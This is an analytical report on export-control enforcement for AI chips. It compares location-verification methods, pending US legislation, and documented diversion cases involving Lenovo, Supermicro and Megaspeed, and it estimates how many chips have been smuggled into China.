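Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ping-based checks with satellite positioning, network mapping, inventory software and several kinds of inspection. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. Feldgoise still sees serious limits to ping-based checks and recommends inspections to follow up on their results.

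Even a perfect location check would not identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its signals would be the same in both cases. Location checks are therefore useful mainly against physical smuggling, not against remote rentals or purchases through foreign subsidiaries.

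### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has similar software, called Fleet Intelligence. It announced the software in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia confirmed that the data could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether this could prevent smuggling. The software estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

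Nvidia made the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States on November 30, 2026, the day before its chief executive faced questions in the House. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS can use the records in its audits, and Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after shipment.

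Neoclouds are a sensible group to start with, because they buy many chips and rent them to others. But the software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and it had also sold many newer chips. Most of these are probably in places that raise little concern, but the software also seems to leave out some riskier buyers, such as small distributors that never run the chips themselves.

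A customer who intends to smuggle chips won't install the software on them in China. Nvidia would have to notice that chips it had sold to a neocloud never reported, or stopped reporting, and then find out why. The requirement's effect will depend on what Nvidia does about those chips and whether it tells BIS.

US authorities have also hidden location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report that Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. A tracker in a crate can lead investigators to a smuggler's warehouse, but it won't show where the servers go after they leave the crate, and hiding one in every shipment would be impractical.

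### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require chip designers to build in a means of verifying each chip's location (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (WTFVote, *Chip Security Act*).

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad or changing hands there. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. It need not be in the chip. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits at the data center would count. The department would choose which mechanism to require,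 so the bill could become law without any chip having to respond to a ping.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) offered another option, under which a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, could certify that all the chips were accounted for if it kept continuous, secure control of them. This would make compliance easier for an American cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, for example, because it could certify its own chips.

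Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a data center could prepare for them. The inspection formula supports her objection, since it fails if the operator can bring servers back before the inspection. But "periodic" doesn't rule out short notice, and the Commerce Department could require it in its detailed rules.

The Chip Security Act is in the same defense bill as the AI Overwatch Act, so as of December 9, 2026, it was also awaiting votes in both chambers. According to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, the third chip measure slated for that bill in July was the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment.

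### Reports, resale notices and audits

Some checks require no new technology or additional US officials. For example, the Chip Security Act would require companies to report tampering or diversion, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025*, a summary of the bill as introduced. Such a requirement costs little, but it works only if companies follow up on their deliveries and are willing to report any diversion they find.

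Employees may know more than their company admits, so even one informant could save an export control officer many fruitless visits. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward and protect people who tell BIS about export violations, including the violator's own employees. The Senate passed it in May 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but it still needed to pass the House.

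Resale notices would help BIS track servers that change hands years after their first sale. An owner would have to tell BIS who was buying the server and give its serial number. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry, which could hold these notices. Suppose the registry lists 1,000 servers at a data center, and the operator reports that 930 are running, 50 have gone to a named buyer and 20 have failed. Officials can ask the buyer to confirm the 50 and the operator for evidence of the 20 failures, since a smuggler could easily describe missing servers as broken.

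Regular inventories of this kind are cheap because the operator does the work, but they are easy to fake if nobody checks them. CSET found that inventory software, video inspections and mail-in inspections all fell short on security. In a video inspection, for example, an operator could point the camera at the same server twice.

Independent auditors, who far outnumber export control officers, could check the inventories on site, and the data center could pay them. Because the data center would then be the auditors' customer, BIS would need to approve the auditors and repeat some of their visits. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out a range of checks that governments could introduce within about a year.

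According to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, BIS must now report to Congress every year, even without a request, on end-use checks and certain license applications involving companies on its Entity List and its list of military end users.

### Objections to location checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But Nvidia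 has since required a tool that relies partly on signal delays, which makes it hard to argue that the idea is infeasible, though it is still largely untested against customers who try to cheat.

The direct cost seems small. IAPS estimates that a ping-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and a firmware update could add the function to chips, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Following up on the results would cost more. If BIS monitored a million chips and one in a thousand failed to respond for innocent reasons, it would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate. Many would come from the same few sites, and a phone call could settle some of them, but BIS makes fewer than 2,000 end-use checks a year for all goods.

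Nvidia's main objection is about chip security, and its slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" these. The clause it quotes is weaker, stating only that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. The group's privacy argument is stronger, because a ping can measure delay without showing what the chip is computing. Still, any new code that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe, so its safety depends on how well the designer writes and tests it.

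Chinese officials may not believe that a location check is different from a hidden control. They raised security concerns about the H20 in 2025, when no American law required such a check. Beijing already limits H200 imports to help its own chipmakers, and a mandatory check would give it another reason to keep the chips out. Suspicion of the chips would do more damage in countries that the United States wants as customers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls inside the chips would preserve global trust in American technology.

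Supporters expect the opposite effect on sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips were, instead of choosing between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. That is plausible for a Malaysian company that must now wait for a license because other buyers in its country have diverted chips. But the company would gain only if BIS relaxed its license requirements in return, and it would be worse off than before if it had to accept tracking and still needed a license.

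Some data centers keep their chips off the internet for security, so the chips can't respond to a ping. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests on-site audits for these data centers, in which inspectors would check the chips against a list of serial numbers.

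## How chips were diverted and which checks missed it

Three diversion cases are documented well enough to compare, but the strength of the evidence varies. In "Operation Gatekeeper", a Houston businessman pleaded guilty. The largest server case of 2026 rests on an indictment, which is only an accusation. The third case, Megaspeed, is still under investigation, and no charges against the company had been reported as of November 11, 2026.

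### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu bought the chips through his company, Hao Global. He and the company pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The department announced the case on December 8, the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

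Hsu's supplier was Lenovo, which sells servers and Nvidia hardware to businesses. In October 2024, Lenovo sold Hsu 60 circuit boards, each with up to eight H100s, for a total of $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The Wire China examined the court documents and found no indication that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

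A sale within the United States needs no export license, so no official reviewed the buyer and only Lenovo's own customer checks applied to this order. Lenovo said it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The chips left the country for Hong Kong the next month.

In January 2025, Hsu placed a much larger order, for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s totaling $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, funded the deposit. It wired Hsu $1.5 million two days before he paid Lenovo the same amount, so Lenovo would have seen only Hsu's payment.

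Lenovo could still have checked whether the Thai company had room for the chips. The chips would fill 300 servers and draw about 3 megawatts before cooling, so the company would have needed a sizable data center. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told The Wire China that the question for a company like Lenovo is whether it should have done better due diligence. He didn't blame Nvidia, which can depend on a server maker's checks even when its own are perfect.

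Agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) caught the Thai order and detained the first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. But the scheme continued, and prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, had workers disguise later shipments as ordinary computer parts. A license requirement does little to stop disguised shipments, because officials don't know they contain anything that needs a license.

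The operation collapsed after someone told agents in May 2025 about chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent and then removed the chips. The smugglers apparently believed that thieves had taken them, and an associate paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account. Agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips in total, about a third of the $160 million.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for February 18, 2026. Prosecutors also charged Gong and Benlin Yuan, the head of a Beijing IT company's American subsidiary. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston in early 2026.

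Fortune Global also shows how little a company register may reveal about who controls a company. The register listed one person as the sole owner, but The Wire China found several signs that a logistics company in Shenzhen controlled it, including a website registration and a supplier's regulatory filings. Such control would not have changed the license requirement, because exports to Hong Kong needed a license anyway, but it would have mattered a great deal if Fortune Global had been in Singapore.

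### The Supermicro server case

On March 19, 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations.

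A Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. The defendants allegedly helped it prepare false documents that named it as the end user. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they have not said how much of the $2.5 billion worth reached China in total.

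As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors say Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data center space.

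If this is true, the people who saw the warning signs lacked the authority to act on them. Liaw was a senior vice president in charge of business development, so he outranked most of the people who might have stopped the sales. The false leases also show why a seller that asks for proof of space or electricity has to confirm it with the landlord or the power company. A buyer can forge a lease as easily as an end-user statement.

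The defendants allegedly used replicas to try to pass physical checks. When Supermicro audited Company-1's warehouse in August 2025, the warehouse held non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same copies for a BIS inspection in December. Security cameras recorded the preparations. The department describes them as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it succeeded.

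Replacing every server with a replica should be easier to detect than replacing a few. If an inspector examines 20 servers and recognizes one replica in ten, the chance of noticing is 18 percent when a tenth of the servers are replicas and 88 percent when all of them are. If all of them are replicas, an inspector who has the operator switch on any one server would find out at once. Inspecting sealed boxes in a warehouse is a much weaker check, and a customer that still has thousands of expensive servers in boxes months after delivery should have to explain why.

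Both inspections also came late. Supermicro's audit came about three months after the alleged shipments of that spring, and BIS's visit about seven months after. By then, even a perfect inspection could only have revealed the loss and prevented further sales.

The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how the investigation began. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun the day the court unsealed the indictment, and Chang was a fugitive at the time. All three face up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge. The allegations were still untested in court that April.

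Supermicro is not a defendant. It put the two employees on leave and dropped the contractor, Fox News reported. Liaw later resigned from the board. Charles Liang, the chief executive, said the three had deceived the company, and its independent directors opened an investigation that also covers its export compliance program. Lenovo can more easily argue that it was deceived, because an outside customer lied to it, while one of the people accused of deceiving Supermicro sat on its board.

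### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. That would be nearly five times what Company-1 spent at Supermicro. But the figure doesn't come from either company's accounts, and it could include chips that were never delivered.

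Megaspeed is suspected of sending restricted chips to China, which would have been illegal without a license. It is separately suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips in Southeast Asia, as McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Such rentals generally needed no license until November 2026, but Megaspeed's chip purchases would have needed one if it had a Chinese parent company.

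The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

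The departments did not publish what the check found or what Megaspeed had declared about its end users. Their timeline suggests that Nvidia acted only after investigators asked about the customer, though Nvidia may have had its own doubts before then. Commerce had been suspicious since 2024, but the departments' statement doesn't mention any warning to Nvidia before the request for records.

After the check, the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. Accounts differ on what happened to Commerce's own inquiry. According to 吳's *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (2026), The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that it stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from prosecutors.

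The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they did not mention the pause or the general counsel in their statement. A civil agency may well pause its own inquiry when prosecutors take over, so a pause alone would not show that Nvidia had influenced the inquiry. The dates of the lawyer's call and the prosecutors' request would help show whether it had.

On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to sell them anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will deny applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites only a "significant risk" that the companies are or will be involved in diversion, and doesn't state that any diversion occurred.

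The listing came 17 months after BIS inspected Megaspeed. That delay is hard to justify if Megaspeed was listed because of the risk of future diversion, since officials don't need to prove a crime before listing a company. Prosecutors may have had reasons to avoid a public step during their investigation. Nvidia had also stopped selling directly to Megaspeed, but Megaspeed could have tried to buy from server makers and distributors before it was listed.

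Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable American and local laws. It said in November that it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could be persuasive evidence on whether chips were smuggled if the law firm compared serial numbers with Nvidia's delivery records. The law firm would also need to examine customer accounts and payments to find out who had rented the chips.

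Jensen Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said that recent reports had raised further questions, and that Nvidia was investigating and would cooperate with the government.

A company should not leave the vetting of a customer to anyone with a personal interest in that customer.

Several inquiries were open in early December. The Justice Department was leading the criminal investigation, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had said his country would continue its own, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). House members questioned Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours on December 1 and released the transcript three days later. Mollman and Feldman reported that the Senate Banking Committee had authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear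 voluntarily on December 17.

### Huang's two statements

In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of chip diversion. He argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, so nobody could smuggle one in a backpack, and that buyers monitor themselves carefully.

The cases do not support the argument that AI systems are hard to smuggle because they are heavy. Hsu bought circuit boards, which are far smaller than a full system. Smugglers can also send heavy servers by ordinary freight, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro case.

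In May 2025, BIS agents removed Hsu's chips from the New Jersey warehouse, and Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records. Prosecutors now say that servers worth more than half a billion dollars reached China between late April and mid-May. Huang may not have known any of this when he spoke. The government had evidence of diversion by then, but it had not yet made the Hsu case public, and BIS's request for records did not prove that Megaspeed had done anything wrong.

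Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened its December 3, 2026 hearing by listing smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access as ways around the controls, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Of these, Huang acknowledged only smuggling. He called the supply chain "complicated and vast" and said there were "sources of leakages" along it, according to Caro.

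By then it would have been very hard to keep denying the problem, because Hsu's guilty plea had been public for almost a year. In early 2026 Nvidia was already making a different argument, telling The Wire China that building data centers from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", and that it didn't support or repair restricted products. This argument is about how useful smuggled chips are, and it could be true even if many chips were smuggled.

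Huang's description of leaks along the supply chain fits the two prosecutions. In both, the chips went through a large, established server maker, and the false end user appeared one step further down the chain. The description fits Megaspeed less well if the reports of its deals with Nvidia are right, because Nvidia would then have been dealing directly with the suspected diverter.

### Where the checks failed

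| Case | Deception | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu's first order | False end user in the United States | Lenovo's customer checks | Lenovo made the sale |
| Hsu's Thai order | False end user in Thailand | Lenovo's checks, then BIS at the border | Lenovo accepted the order, but BIS detained the first shipment |
| Company-1 (alleged) | False end user, then replicas at inspection | Supermicro's holds and audits, then a BIS visit | Executives worked against the holds, and the inspections came after the diversion |
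| Megaspeed (suspected) | Not established | Nvidia's vetting, then a BIS visit | Nvidia stopped selling, but BIS has not published its findings |

Hsu's chips were meant for China from the start, and prosecutors allege the same about Company-1's servers. The information was false at the time of the sale, so a resale notice or a yearly inventory would have come too late to prevent the first shipments. Only Megaspeed might turn out to involve a real data center whose chips or customers changed after delivery.

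The seller's checks are not known to have exposed any of the three cases. A tip and a border inspection led agents to Hsu's chips, and Commerce's monitoring led it to Megaspeed. Supermicro's compliance team came closest, but if the indictment is right, it couldn't keep its holds in place.

The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another case, an alleged attempt to buy chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand. Prosecutors in Florida also charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. In their November statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice counted 17 people charged in six chip investigations under the Trump administration.

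### What the current rules would catch

BIS has added several requirements since these sales. The table shows how the main ones would apply to each case, assuming the allegations against Company-1 are true.

| Duty now in force | Hsu's US order | Hsu's Thai order | Company-1 | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller must resolve warning signs | Possibly | Possibly | Only if executives respected the holds | Possibly |
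| License for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | No | Yes, if the exporter declared the chips | Only if it was in one of these countries | Yes |
| Headquarters test | No | No | No, unless it had a Chinese parent | Only if it had a Chinese parent |
| License for large rentals to Chinese companies | No | No | No | Yes, above 12 million TPP |
| BIS check abroad after delivery | No | Only after the chips were gone | Only if inspectors recognized the replicas | Yes for missing chips, no for rentals |

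Hsu's domestic order would still be the hardest to stop because none of the new license requirements applies to a buyer who claims the chips will be used in the United States. Stopping it would again depend on the seller, though BIS's May 2025 guidance gives Lenovo a clearer list of warning signs. Smugglers may find domestic purchases more attractive now that BIS has tightened sales to Southeast Asia.

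The Thai order would need a license today, because BIS's November 2026 rule covers Thailand. BIS could then contact the supposed end user before any chips left. But Hsu's associates allegedly switched to false descriptions of the goods when the declared route failed, and only inspections or informants can do much to detect those. The case gives BIS a better reason for including Thailand in the rule than it has offered for including Brazil.

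Prosecutors have not said which country Company-1 is in. If it is one of the five, Supermicro would have needed BIS's approval for each sale. The wait alone would have slowed the alleged diversion of $510 million, which took only a few weeks. However, BIS would have received the same false leases as Supermicro's compliance team, and it makes so few checks before shipment that it might well have approved the sale without inspecting the building.

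Location checks would work best against this kind of fraud because a replica server can't respond to a signal. But no law requires them yet, and Nvidia's tracking software would help only if someone at Nvidia or Supermicro asked why $2.5 billion worth of servers had never come online.

The new rules would have affected Megaspeed most. Its purchases in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand would now require licenses even without the Entity List. The rental rule would probably apply too if its reported purchases are roughly accurate. The rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is about $20 million worth of H200s, so renting 1 percent of $12 billion worth of such chips to Chinese companies would put Megaspeed at about six times the threshold.

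Megaspeed's place on the Entity List now makes it much harder for the company to buy more chips, but doesn't take away the ones it already has. BIS named seven companies and recorded 7Road International as an alias, which should block the obvious substitute buyers but not a newly created firm.

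## How much diversion there is and whether visibility reduces it

Smugglers had probably brought the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s into China by the end of 2025. Nobody knows the number to within a factor of two. It is even harder to tell whether end-user rules have reduced smuggling, partly because people mean different things when they call such a rule effective.

### Four measures of success

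A visibility rule could lead smugglers to divert fewer chips, make buyers pay more and wait longer, help officials detect more cases, or leave restricted users with less computing power. These effects don't always occur together. The last is the purpose of the controls and the hardest to measure.

| Change | Chips diverted | Black-market price | Cases detected | Chinese computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
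| Officials inspect more sites, but smugglers carry on as before | Same | Same | Up | Same |
| Buyers switch from smuggled chips to legal rentals | Down | Down | Down | About the same |
| Chinese demand grows | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| The United States bans a chip that was legal before | Up | Up | Up | Probably down |

Something similar to the last row happened in 2025, after BIS began requiring a license for Nvidia's H20 in April. By then China had imported H20s equal to about 220,000 H100s, or roughly 50,000 a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Over the next three months, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Epoch AI converts that to about 44,000 H100 equivalents, so the reported smuggling nearly matched the lost H20 imports. Some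 of that smuggling would have happened without the ban, so China's total supply most likely fell while smuggling rose.

An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts a chip to H100 equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so an H200 counts as one and a B200 as about 2.3.

### How many chips have reached China

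CNAS (2025) made an influential early estimate of how many chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied around 100,000 H100s in total. CNAS considered these data patchy and also used press reports. Epoch AI gives the estimate's range as 20,000 to 800,000, while CNAS's press release, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), gives it as 10,000 to "several hundred thousand".

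Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling to China and got a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a third of China's computing power. For the first, it added up alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and got a median of about 530,000 through 2025. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the volume each one sells and got about 700,000.

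SemiAnalysis gives the highest figure for diversion. It compares shipments from the countries that make AI servers with the chips and data centers it can find outside China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported on December 4 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

The number of H100 equivalents that 1.5 gigawatts can power depends on the chips. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip H200 server, 1.5 gigawatts would run 150,000 servers, or 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, servers worth $2.5 billion would need over 100 megawatts. Epoch AI counts the same servers, about half of them with B200s, as 141,000 H100 equivalents. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power at most 2.1 million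 H100 equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Original figure | H100 equivalents | 90% range in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | Apparently to late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Roughly 1.2 to 2.1 million | None given |

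The estimates' different dates could explain much of the gap between the last two rows. Epoch AI estimated that 480,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled in 2025 alone. If smuggling continued at that pace, the total would have reached about 1.1 million by early December 2026, not far below the low end of SemiAnalysis's estimate.

The methods also err in different directions. SemiAnalysis may count a chip as missing when it is in a warehouse or an unreported data center. Only subscribers can see its detailed data, so outsiders can't check the total. Counts based on documents are far too low, because careful smugglers keep the chips' names out of the records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips that the records name. It found 50 shipments of restricted chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million,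 about half a percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

The first three estimates support each other less than they seem to. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS. All three rely on many of the same news reports.

### Why the range is so wide

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's database. Megaspeed accounts for 111,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents, because Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in a late-2025 audit. Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them. If that is right, the total falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

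The larger uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25 percent of it, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If confirmed cases came to 200,000 H100 equivalents, the true total would be 2 million at a 10 percent detection rate and 250,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI based the 25 percent figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

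This method is also a poor way to judge enforcement. Suppose smugglers divert 400,000 H100 equivalents and officials detect 25 percent, or 100,000. Better visibility then raises the detection rate to 50 percent, while smuggling stays the same. Officials now detect 200,000, and an analyst who still assumes a 25 percent rate concludes that smuggling has doubled to 800,000. The vendor model doesn't have this flaw, but vendors may stop advertising when enforcement tightens, and the model would then miss sales that continue in private.

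### Black-market prices

In December 2025 a B300 server, which holds eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, cost about 4 million yuan (roughly $600,000) on the Chinese black market, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), gives Shenzhen prices of 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April 2026, over 15 million in September and over 17 million (about $2.5 million) on October 10. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported $2.8 million on November 9.

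BIS's remote access rule came out ten days later. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) then found offers of up to $3.4 million for a server, and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reported $3 million in early December. So the price had more than quadrupled before the rule and rose by perhaps 10 to 20 percent after it.

Earlier enforcement probably explains some of the increase. 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) attributed June's price of about $1.1 million mainly to an American crackdown on transit routes. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) also linked that month's increases to a customs freeze, and reported that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price. Nvidia was also restricting rentals before BIS did. Downing's report mentions a 51 percent non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's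 overseas cloud partners.

Speculation explains some of it too. A would-be broker told Caijing that he had joined a crowd of 40 or 50 people outside a Shenzhen hotel, hoping to meet the owner of some B300s. Everyone he asked was another middleman. Rising prices also lead sellers to break contracts. If a seller has promised a server for 7 million yuan and the market price reaches 13 million by delivery, he can pay a 30 percent penalty of 2.1 million, sell the server to someone else and still make 3.9 million more than he would have from the original deal. The same server can appear in several offers, and some offers don't correspond to any real server.

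Even a real price increase doesn't show that fewer chips are getting through, because growing demand would raise both prices and smuggling. Caijing puts the factory price at about $550,000 per server, around $2.5 million below the current Shenzhen price, which leaves smugglers a lot of money for bribes and false paperwork.

Reports of availability are a little more informative. In the summer of 2025, a distributor told the Financial Times that the trade was like a seafood market and "There's no shortage". In December 2026, according to 方, Shenzhen resellers said that B300s had sold out and buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. This is consistent with tighter supply, but a large enough rise in demand could also have caused it, and Ferreira found servers openly on offer a week earlier.

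方 reported that the cost of renting B300s in China had risen by nearly 10 percent since mid-November. In the United States it fell about 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. A worldwide surge in demand would have raised both, so the cause was probably specific to China. The remote access rule is the obvious candidate, but Nvidia also said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, and two weeks of rents aren't enough to separate the two effects.

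### Trade through Southeast Asia

Customs data cover more chips than court cases do. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese importers have less reason than foreign exporters to hide the goods, because selling these chips isn't illegal in China.

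Customs services also disagree about legal trade. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia causes a mismatch even if no one broke the law. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no license.

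Their better evidence is the price per unit. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, which would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each server held eight chips as powerful as the B200, together they would equal about 500,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling in 2025.

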